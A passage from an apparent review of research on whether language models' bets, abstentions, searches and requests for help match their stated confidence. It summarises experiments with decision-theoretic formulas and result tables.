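Barkan and colleagues estimated each model's rule for accepting contracts. An agent that maximizes expected profit should accept a contract whenever its chance of success *p* is above 50%, because the expected profit is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 dollars. For each level of accumulated profit *w*, the researchers found the cutoff in stated confidence that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all the choices.

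The cutoffs also imply how much each model values gains and losses. At the cutoff $p_T$ a consistent agent is indifferent between accepting and declining. The utility *u* that it expects to gain from success must therefore equal what it expects to lose from failure:

$$p_T\,[u(w+1) - u(w)] = (1-p_T)\,[u(w) - u(w-1)]$$

Suppose an agent that has earned nothing so far has a cutoff of 70%, and set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1. Then 0.7 = −0.3*u*(−1), so *u*(−1) is about −2.3, which means that losing a dollar counts for more than twice as much as gaining one. The researchers found this kind of risk aversion in every model. They concluded that the models chose approximately rationally given their stated confidence, but made poor decisions because that confidence was too high.

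The same choices could come from an agent that cares only about average profit but says 70% when it believes 50%, since it too would accept only when it states 70% or more. Sonnet 3.5 may have become more cautious because a small fall in confidence pushed many contracts below its cutoff, or because its belief fell further than the number it reported. Because every contract had the same stakes, the data can't separate caution about losses from inflated reports of confidence. Bets at known odds would help by measuring the agent's attitude to risk separately.

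A close match between forecasts and choices also does not establish that the forecast guided the choice. The models had to write the percentage and then the decision on the same line, so a model might have produced a decision to fit the number it had just written. In the chess games, choices matched forecasts much less closely. Joshi examined 91 captures on turns when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had named at least two possible royal pieces. Only 24 of the captured pieces were among those it had named, about what chance would produce. In one game, the model won by capturing the royal piece, to which it had given a probability of zero.

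## Do bets, abstentions and changes of answer match stated confidence?

An agent's choices can reveal its beliefs because an action that makes sense at one probability may not make sense at another. Suppose an agent accepts a bet that pays $1 if its fix works and costs $1 if it fails, but turns down the same bet when failure costs $4. If it cares only about its average winnings, it must believe that the fix has between a 50% and an 80% chance of working. Bets at odds in between would narrow the range. The contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered all had the same stakes, so each choice could show only whether the agent's belief was above or below a single cutoff.

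As with those contracts, an agent may refuse a bet because it is cautious about losses rather than because it doubts its answer. Suppose the agent states 85% confidence in its fix but turns down the second bet. If it also turns down the same bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 85 red balls out of 100, it is being cautious. If it accepts the urn bet, it is probably less confident in the fix than it states.

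### When an agent should abstain

Answering a question is also a kind of bet if the agent could have declined. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and abstaining earns 0. An agent with confidence *c* expects to score

$$c - (1-c)L = c(1+L) - L$$

by answering. This is above zero only when

$$c > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If the agent loses 1 point for a wrong answer, it should answer when its confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 80% if it loses 4 points and to 99% if it loses 99 points.

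A prompt can also state the threshold *t* directly. Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed telling models that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*, so that answering has the higher expected score only when confidence is above *t*. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) uses a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, which gives the same threshold.

Declining to answer can also inconvenience the user, who may have to look for help elsewhere. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a penalty *R* for needless refusals, which lowers the confidence at which answering is worthwhile to (*L* − *R*)/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for an error. With a penalty of 4 for errors and 2 for refusals, answering is worthwhile from 40% confidence. An agent that answers at 50% confidence despite a four-point penalty for errors may therefore be acting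 on its belief, if its training penalized refusal in some way that the stated scores leave out.

### Penalties that barely change behaviour

Raising the penalty for errors should make an agent abstain more often. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a framework called RiskEval. Ten models, most of them from 2025, were given questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), GPQA Diamond and GSM8K (school maths problems). The prompt stated a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer, so the confidence needed to make answering worthwhile ranged from 9% to 99%. The models stated their confidence and could answer or abstain.

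Whatever the penalty, the models almost never abstained and their stated confidence hardly changed. At high penalties, they still answered questions when their stated confidence was far below the threshold for answering. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano stated 68% confidence on average when the penalty was 10 points or more, although answering at those penalties requires at least 91%. Its decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence 0.5% of the time.

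The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. To make scores comparable across penalties, the researchers divided each score by one plus the penalty. The last column shows what each model would have scored by abstaining whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Actual score | Score if it had followed its stated confidence |
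|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |

Every model would have scored higher if it had used its stated confidence to decide when to abstain, though much of the improvement comes from answering fewer questions. All ten would still have scored below zero, which is the score for abstaining on every question. Their stated confidences were too high to pick out the few questions worth answering.

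Decisions can also match stated confidence when that confidence is far too high. An agent that always stated 100% confidence and always answered would have perfect agreement, however often it was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best agreement of the ten models on these questions, but its calibration error was 0.73. It stated such high confidence that answering often looked justified.

The prompt asked for "your best answer", which may have discouraged abstention. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to abstain when the stated confidence was too low, and it made almost no difference, but they kept the request for a best answer.

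Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows how much such wording can matter. He applied Kalai and colleagues' rule to 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on 500 factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When he added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The models answered too often without the line and too rarely with it, and the threshold had little effect in either case.

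Without the extra line, the higher threshold even reduced abstention by 5.5 points. On average, models declined 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one. An agent that follows the rule and has fixed beliefs would never do this. An evaluation that reports only abstention rates would not detect these reversals.

To test whether the models lacked a good estimate or failed to apply the rule, Moon showed each model its own answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. They scored 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and the answer and posed the choice in the abstract. At least in small models, then, part of the failure is in applying the rule.

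Frontier models seem to respond to the stakes, though imperfectly. Moon reports that the four models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but scored worse at 75% and 90% than they would have by always abstaining. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) told models how many points they would get for right answers, wrong answers and refusals in multiple-choice tests. Frontier models also refused more in these tests as the penalty grew, but did not maximise their scores. They chose better when the researchers separated the decision whether to answer from the work of answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence predicts which questions a model declines.

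A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model, rather than letting the model decide when to abstain. Moon did this with each model's P(True) score for its own answer, after recalibrating the scores on questions with known answers. At a threshold of 50%, the models answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" line, they had answered only 7%. The method depends on having suitable questions for recalibration. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another, the models scored worse at a threshold of 75% than if they had always abstained.

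### Bets, searches and challenges

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared models' confidence with three other kinds of choice. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small). Depending on the experiment, they measured confidence by asking the model for a number, reading token probabilities or sampling repeated answers.

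In the first experiment, the models had $100 to bet on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The prompt gave a market probability for each question. The right side of such a bet depends on how the agent's belief compares with the market's. If the market says 25% and the agent believes 40%, it should bet on Yes, even though it thinks No is more likely. An agent that wants to maximise its average winnings should stake all its money. One with logarithmic utility, for which each extra dollar matters less, should stake a fraction

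$$f = \frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

on Yes, where *p* is its belief, *q* is the market probability and *p* is larger.

The researchers first checked whether the models could do this for a fair coin, with the market giving heads a probability of 25% or 75%. Six of the seven models always bet on the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also staked exactly the right amount every time. Gemma failed in two of the four conditions.

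On the real questions, models bet on the side favoured by their confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against it more often than not. With logarithmic utility, most models would have come closer to the best bets by not betting. The bets weren't random, since each model mostly chose the same sides under both kinds of utility, but they didn't match the models' measured confidence.

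The mismatch may also arise because the models gave their confidence before they saw the market probability and placed their bets after seeing it. A forecaster who learns what many other people think has good reason to move her estimate towards theirs. If she moves all the way, neither side of the bet is attractive, but the prompt still required a bet, so her choice would match her earlier estimate about half the time. This could explain much of the inconsistency, though not why the GPT models bet against their earlier estimates most of the time. The coin toss can't rule out this explanation, because a market price gives no reason to doubt that a fair coin lands heads half the time.

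In the second experiment, the models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues told the models that the tool would give reliably correct answers. They sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and how often the model answered without searching, which doesn't require assuming a threshold for being unsure. A correlation of +1 means that the model searched less in each more confident group. Most correlations were positive but well below 1, and two were close to zero: Mistral's with stated confidence and Llama's with token probabilities. Because searching carried no penalty, the experiment doesn't show how much the models would have given up for help.

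The third experiment tested whether models keep the answers they are most confident in when challenged. The researchers used four sets of questions, on code, facts, science and maths. After each answer, the user replied with a challenge such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", and the researchers recorded whether the model changed its answer. When confidence was measured by token probabilities, average scores on the same −1 to +1 scale were 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.76 for Gemma, 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.42 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama. The GPT models were the most consistent here even though they had mostly bet against their own confidence, so consistency in one kind of choice seems to be a poor predictor of consistency in another.

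These scores also depend heavily on how confidence is measured. On the factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 with token probabilities, which means it tended to defend answers less often when it was more confident, but +0.64 with sampling, which suggests the opposite. A rank correlation over ten groups also doesn't measure the size of the effect. A model that defended 90% of its least confident answers and 91% of its most confident ones could still score +1.

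Better-calibrated models did not reliably make more consistent choices. Across eight comparisons, calibration's correlation with consistency averaged 0.17, compared with 0.51 for task performance. These figures are very uncertain because, with only seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. The individual correlations for calibration ranged from −0.46 to 0.69. Still, there is good reason to expect a weak link, because an agent that states 56% confidence on every task can be perfectly calibrated even when its choices distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

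The size of a model's bet can also be used to measure its confidence. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models predict whether six other models would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly. In one condition, the three predicting models also bet between 1 and 100,000 units of a made-up currency on each prediction, at even odds.

| Stake | Number of bets | Predictions that were right |
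|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

Larger bets were clearly more reliable, but part of the pattern may come from timing. The models started with a million units to spread over 150 bets, or less than 7,000 per bet. By the last of the four rounds they had 4.3 million on average, so they could bet much more on each question. Their accuracy had also risen from 75% to 87%, because they learned the results after each round. So large bets would have been more accurate than small ones even if the models had bet the same amount on every question within a round.

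Betting didn't clearly improve the predictions, which were 81.5% accurate with bets and 79.1% without (p = 0.089). Todasco didn't ask for probabilities, so the study can't show whether the stakes matched stated confidence. The models also bet on other models' answers, and a model may judge its own work differently.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

The studies so far mostly compare one measure of confidence with one choice at a time. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single hidden number could account for many different answers about the same unknown. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. The unknowns were whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

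Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. One asked for a probability, and two asked the model to choose from five levels of likelihood. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 presented each of four thresholds in three ways. For a threshold of 20%, for example, one prompt told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 if not. The third described missing a sick patient as four times as bad as screening a healthy one. An agent that maximises its expected score would give the same answer to all three.

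The analysis works as follows:

1. Assume that the model has one belief *z* about each case, between 0 and 1.
2. For each decision prompt, fit a curve that gives the chance of a "yes" at each value of *z*. The chance must rise with *z*, but the curve can be steep or shallow, and the point at which "yes" becomes more likely than "no" can be anywhere.
3. Set the scale of *z* so that the model's stated probabilities equal it on average.
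4. For new cases, estimate *z* from some of the answers and use it to predict the others.

For decision prompt *j*, the curve is

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{1-\Pr(\text{yes})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

If a model's answers were largely unrelated, beliefs estimated from some of them would be useless for predicting the rest.

For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together.

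They also estimated the belief at which each model switched from "no" to "yes". For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they show in detail, this switching point was close to the threshold in the prompt, however the threshold was presented. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. Their answers still varied with the hidden number, but the same number led to different actions depending on the wording.

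This is good evidence that capable models act on something like a belief, but it bears less directly on overconfidence. The thresholds ran only from 5% to 33%, while an overconfident agent does the most harm when it wrongly believes it has passed a threshold of 80% or 90%. The unknowns were also facts about patients, players and experiments, not whether the model's own work was right.

### Why the results conflict

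One possible explanation is that newer models are stronger. Pal and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, while GPT-5.6 Terra is more recent, and Smolin and Wilder found a clear trend with capability in their own data. But stronger models are not always more consistent under challenge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less consistent than the much weaker GPT-4o mini.

Lei and colleagues found something similar among 20 recent models, which they tested on questions that the models should either answer or refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 80% for GPT-5. Turning on reasoning in four other models also raised accuracy and made them refuse too rarely. The study shows that stronger models can still decide badly, but it doesn't show whether they act against their beliefs,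 because it didn't compare their decisions with their stated confidence.

The number of prompts matters too, because a single answer is a noisy sign of belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and give a probability each time. About half of the variation between estimates for the same case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. A model that states its confidence in one conversation and bets in another may therefore reason differently in each, and both answers may fit what it believed at the time. This could explain some of the inconsistency in the betting and search experiments, but not the RiskEval results, because there the models gave their confidence and their decision in the same reply.

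A third possibility is that a model has a usable belief but converts it poorly into a number. For example, it might reliably rank patients by risk but state probabilities that are all too high. This would make any comparison with an exact threshold unreliable, as in RiskEval or the bets. It wouldn't affect the search and challenge experiments, which use only the order of the confidences, yet consistency there was still far from perfect. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) gives another example, in which a model was asked for the probabilities of its own choices in a simulated market. Those probabilities implied a markedly different demand curve from its actual choices.

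The type of action probably matters as well. Smolin and Wilder always listed both options and asked the model to pick one. In RiskEval, a model had to ignore a request for a best answer in order to abstain. The results from small models show that merely naming abstention as a possible reply can change behaviour far more than the stakes do. Researchers could easily mistake a habit of answering for high confidence.

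All these studies involve short exchanges. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) followed agents as they reasoned about moves in simple grid worlds. The uncertainty they reported fell as they approached a decision, but changes in individual beliefs didn't consistently explain changes in the action they preferred. Some failures seemed to come from how the agents acted on the information they had, even when it was sufficient.

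### Testing whether a stated probability works as a belief

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests of whether a particular agent's stated probabilities can stand in for its beliefs. Neither test requires knowing what the agent values. The researchers ask the agent for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, then compare both with the truth.

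The first test checks whether the agent uses information that it doesn't report. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% chance of heart disease. If the ones it chooses to diagnose are sick more often than the others, its decisions reflect information that the 30% leaves out. The second test checks whether the agent's choices shift steadily towards the actions that suit sick patients as its stated probability of disease rises.

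The researchers applied both tests to Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, using four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. For most models, the stated probability left out fairly little of the information in the decision. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% or 6% on average for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 at both levels, and by 15% for Llama. On the second test, choices clearly moved with stated probability in nine combinations. Six results were compatible with a weaker relationship, and one, Llama's on children with fever, showed the opposite relationship.

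Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent could pass both tests without reporting its beliefs truthfully. Suppose its actual confidence in three cases is 30%, 50% and 70%, but it states 50%, 70% and 90%. It would pass because the inflated numbers contain the same information as its beliefs, and it is more likely to act when its stated confidence is higher.

Known thresholds can expose this kind of inflation. If the agent in this example is told to act at 70% confidence, it will act only when it states 90%. GPT-5.6 Terra showed little sign of such a shift in threshold in the three domains that Smolin and Wilder studied. An agent that did show one might be inflating its reports, being cautious or applying the rule badly.

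## Experiments on when agents search, check or ask for help

With most of the bets and penalties described so far, a model could only commit to an answer or hold back. An agent with tools can also find out more first by running the tests, opening the file, searching the web or asking a person, and its decision to do so may show how sure it is. Pal and colleagues compared models' confidence with their searches, but searching carried no penalty in their experiment. When checking carries a penalty, researchers can work out when an agent should check and compare that with what it does.

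### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an agent is about to act on a premise, such as a customer's stored address. Acting on a false premise costs 100, acting on a true one costs nothing, and declining to act costs 10. The agent can also pay 2 for a check that always shows whether the premise is true. After the check, it acts if the premise is true and declines if it is false. If *p* is the probability that the premise is false, the expected costs are

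$$\text{act: } 100p \qquad \text{decline: } 10 \qquad \text{check: } 2 + 10p$$

| Probability that the premise is true | Act | Decline | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 2.1 | Act |
| 95% | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | Check |
| 80% | 20 | 10 | 4 | Check |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 11 | Decline |

More generally, let a mistake cost *L*, declining cost *D* and a perfect check cost *c*. Checking is the best choice when

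$$\frac{c}{L-D} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{D}$$

With the numbers above, the agent should check when its confidence in the premise is between 20% and about 97.8%. Above that range it should act without checking, and below it the premise is so likely to be false that checking isn't worthwhile.

An overconfident agent can follow this rule perfectly and still skip checks it should make. Suppose the claims it rates at 99% are true only 80% of the time. It skips the check because it expects to lose an average of 1 point per claim without it, compared with 4 points for checking. It actually loses an average of 20. This agent's estimate is wrong. Another agent might correctly estimate 80% and still act without checking because its decision rule is wrong. Both lose 16 more points per claim than if they had checked, but recalibrating their confidence would help only the first.

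Changing the price of the check can distinguish them. If the price falls from 2 to 0.5, checking becomes worthwhile up to 99.4% confidence, so an agent that is 99% confident and follows the rule should start to check. An agent that ignores the price would behave as before. This test doesn't rely on the agent's stated confidence.

Real checks can also give the wrong result. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out how the best choice changes when the stakes rise but the evidence stays the same. They studied agents that act on memories from earlier sessions, such as a delivery address that may be out of date. Suppose a premise is 95% likely to be true, a check gives the right result 90% of the time, and the losses from checking and declining are the same as before. By their formulas, the agent should act if the loss from a mistake is below about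 76, check if it is between 76 and about 1,320, and decline without checking if it is higher. Above that upper limit, checking first is worse on average than declining outright, because the premise would still have a 0.6% chance of being false after a confirming result. An agent that seldom checks when the stakes are highest may therefore be behaving sensibly, provided it declines to act.

### Separating the estimate from the rule

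DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured the two faults separately in eight models from the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. Each model predicted a recorded human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate the case to a person. If an error is four times as bad as escalating, the model should escalate when its confidence is below 75%, since 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

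The researchers first gave the models a hint with a known accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They fitted a line to each model's escalation rate at different accuracies to find its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. They then removed the hint and recorded how often the model escalated. They took the accuracy that would have produced the same escalation rate with a hint as the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

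The implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that the fitted escalation rate was still above 50% at perfect accuracy. The models' estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. These estimates were largely independent of the thresholds. Mixtral had the highest estimate but was among the most reluctant to act. GPT-5-mini acted readily, although it underestimated its accuracy in most conditions.

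These thresholds weren't errors in themselves, because the prompt did not yet give any costs. The estimates also depend on the assumption that a model responds to its own sense of how accurate it is as it would to an accuracy stated in the prompt. For some models, escalation didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose, so a single threshold describes their behavior only roughly.

When the researchers added a cost, the decision rule turned out to be a large part of the problem. They told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, and kept the accuracy hint in the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice 62% of the time with neither the cost sentence nor extended reasoning, 64% with the cost sentence alone, 62% with reasoning alone and 79% with both. The corresponding figures for GPT-5-mini were 65%, 76%, 73% and 87%. Both models seem to have needed extended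 reasoning to make full use of the cost.

### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

Judging whether an agent should have asked for help normally requires estimating how likely it was to succeed alone. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for this estimate by including conditions in which asking was always the worse choice. The researchers gave seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 2,291 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The models had 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and ran with reasoning mode off.

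A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer 0, whether it came from the model or from an expert. Consulting the expert incurred a fixed fee and a waiting cost, even if the expert was wrong. The researchers combined three levels of expert accuracy (60%, 80% and 95%), three fees and six waiting costs, which gave 54 conditions. If the model's confidence is *z*, the expert's accuracy *a*, the fee *f* and the waiting cost *w*, it should ask only when

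$$z < a - f - w$$

At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer scored at most −0.5, while the model's own answer scored at least 0. The models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases.

All seven models did ask more often when they were less confident. When waiting was free, they asked on 38% to 98% of the questions in the tenth where they were least confident, and on 0% to 52% in the tenth where they were most confident. You and colleagues measured this confidence separately, from the probabilities of the answer options, and recalibrated it on other questions. Its calibration error was only 0.02 to 0.06, so errors in the confidence estimates can't explain most of the mistakes.

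Penalties had little effect on how often models asked for help, or changed it in the wrong direction. Raising the penalty for waiting from 0 to 0.1 should have reduced asking by 10 to 16 percentage points, but it increased asking by 12 to 14 points in four of the models. The expert's accuracy also had little effect. When help carried no penalty, an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 points, but the actual changes ranged from −4.3 to +5.6 points.

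The choice of models may have made the problem look more widespread than it is. The researchers kept only models that asked between 5% and 95% of the time when help from an 80% accurate expert was free, so they left out any that almost never asked. In a smaller experiment with 46 models from nine developers, 28 asked clearly more than 5% of the time at the highest waiting cost, and 16 asked more than half the time. Many models made this mistake often, but a substantial minority showed little or no sign of it.

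Arithmetic tests help locate the fault in the original seven models, which could compare the values of two actions but were bad at calculating them. With the knowledge questions removed, the models could pick the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. They chose the better action in 83% to 99.7% of cases when the prompt gave both expected scores, but in only 58.5% to 69% when it instead gave the two accuracies and the cost. Always making the same choice would have scored 50% on that last test.

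Putting those values in the prompt was a poor remedy in practice. In the original version of the test, adding a table of scores lowered the accuracy of three models' own answers to a set of school science questions by 6 to 36 points. Unrelated text of the same length lowered accuracy much less.

Fine-tuning had mixed effects. The researchers trained three of the models with three different methods and measured regret, the points lost by not taking the better action. Regret fell by 59% to 87% on new questions with costs in the range used for training. But the models became less consistent across combinations of accuracy and cost that gave the same expected score. When these combinations were grouped by expected score, the models made different choices within 5% to 10% of the groups before training and 11% to 31% afterwards.

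Some of that inconsistency may come from responding to the terms at all, because a model that always asks is perfectly consistent. Before training, most choices didn't switch between asking and answering anywhere in the tested range. Training also didn't always carry over to higher costs. For one of the three models, SmolLM3-3B, it increased regret when the waiting cost was between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

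Taking the decision away from the model worked better in another experiment, in which eight models could answer trivia questions themselves or consult a larger model that was right 64% of the time. An external program compared each model's recalibrated confidence with the expected score from consulting, then chose between answers that the two models had already given. The program earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models did when they made the decision. A simpler program that used only each model's overall accuracy did just as well, so the gain came from comparing expected scores rather than from knowing which questions were hard.

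### Did the agent need to search?

Models in commercial assistants are seldom told what a search costs, so an audit of their choices needs another standard for when they should search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) based its standard on the type of question. It gave five models 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which they were unlikely to have seen in training, and 200 about widely known facts. The models could use their vendors' search tools or choose an option that meant "not enough information". They should usually have searched on the news questions and answered the others directly.

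GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions. It answered 38 of those 39 questions correctly, but on the 152 news questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times. These abstentions suggest that Mistral was often uncertain but didn't use the tool that could have resolved its uncertainty, even though it looks overconfident when judged by its searches alone.

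Part of the difference in search rates between the two sets of questions came from their wording. More than half of the news questions contained a cue such as "2025" or "recent", but only one of the general questions did. On news questions without such a cue, search rates fell from 98% to 82% for GPT-5 mini, from 99% to 77% for Grok and from 34% to 2% for Mistral. The models may have reacted partly to words that suggest a current event rather than to a gap in their knowledge.

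The audit had technical problems too. Its indicator recorded a search in every response from Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether or not the model had searched, and the researchers had doubts about the indicator for Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-5 mini never received an instruction, meant for all the models, to search only for current or obscure information. The audit therefore compares products with different prompts and search tools, and most of those products are about a year old.

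A question from recent news doesn't always require a search, either. Without tools, the five models were right on 69% to 79% of the news questions they chose to answer, far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead defined need by what each model could do alone. The researchers ran four small Qwen and Llama models ten times on each question without tools. If a model failed even once, they counted the tool as necessary for that model on that question.

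The models could then use a calculator on 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool on 817 factual questions. They used a tool unnecessarily, or failed to use one when necessary, on 26.5% to 54% of the arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B used the calculator unnecessarily on 38% of the arithmetic problems and failed to use it when necessary on 3.5%. It searched unnecessarily on 13% of the factual questions and failed to search when necessary on 18%. Neither general overconfidence nor general underconfidence can explain both results.

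Some of the missed calls may have been reasonable, because the definition of need is strict. A model that is right 90% of the time will get all ten attempts right only about 35% of the time, so it would usually count as needing the tool. Whether a 90% chance of success is good enough depends on the resources a call uses and the harm a mistake does, and the definition includes neither.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model needed the tool. In most mismatches in the two models they examined, the probe was right but the model chose the wrong action. Using the probe to force or block tool calls reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatches from 42% to 9% on arithmetic and from 30% to 20% on factual questions.

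The researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap". The models' activations contained useful information about when the models would fail. However, a classifier trained on the correct labels can find information that the model doesn't use when making choices, and in that case the classifier's output is not the model's belief.

Even an agent that needs help may not benefit from a particular tool. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven models without a tool, with a tool they had to use, and with a tool they could choose to use. One task was to describe people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs. The table gives factual accuracy scores (out of 1) for four of the models on this task. The last column uses the better of the "no search" and "always search" results for each description.

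| Model | No search | Always search | Free choice | Share searched by choice | Best with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |

Mistral never searched, although searching would have helped it a lot. GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the descriptions and gained nothing on average. Compulsory search worsened 32% of the descriptions that GPT-OSS-120B had already written well without it. The hindsight scores somewhat exaggerate what a better decision rule could achieve, because picking the better of two randomly varying scores raises the average even if search makes no difference. This especially affects GPT-5.5, whose answers vary at random from run to run.

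Wu and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed help before offering them the tool. GPT-OSS-120B's decisions to search mostly matched its replies, but GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying it needed no help. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity predicted whether they needed help better than most models did. Using it to decide when to search raised Mistral's score on the descriptions from 0.70 to 0.79. On difficult maths problems, though, the same approach reduced Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43 by making it use a calculator more often. Predicting whether a tool would improve the answer was much harder than predicting whether the model would fail without it.

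### Checks that cannot change the decision

A check that reduces uncertainty is still worthless if its result won't change what the agent does. For example, an agent that will replace a faulty component whatever the test result has no reason to run the test. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether models recognise this when they work with an unreliable partner. Each of its 324 scenarios involved three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner or help it. The prompt gave all the probabilities and costs needed to calculate the best choice.

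In 74 scenarios, each model could test one of two partners before deciding whether to replace one of them. Testing was worthwhile in 42 scenarios and wasteful in the other 32. The seven models bought 108 unnecessary tests, nearly half of the 224 they could have bought. In 61 cases, the test wouldn't have improved later decisions even if it had been free. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where testing was wasteful, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26. Some models also skipped worthwhile tests, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which skipped 8 of the 42.

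In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss from later decisions by only 0.046. Six of the seven models bought it anyway, and only GPT-5.6 Sol skipped it. Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the 324 scenarios, so such errors aren't inevitable in current models. But these scenarios came with exact rules, and most real tasks don't.

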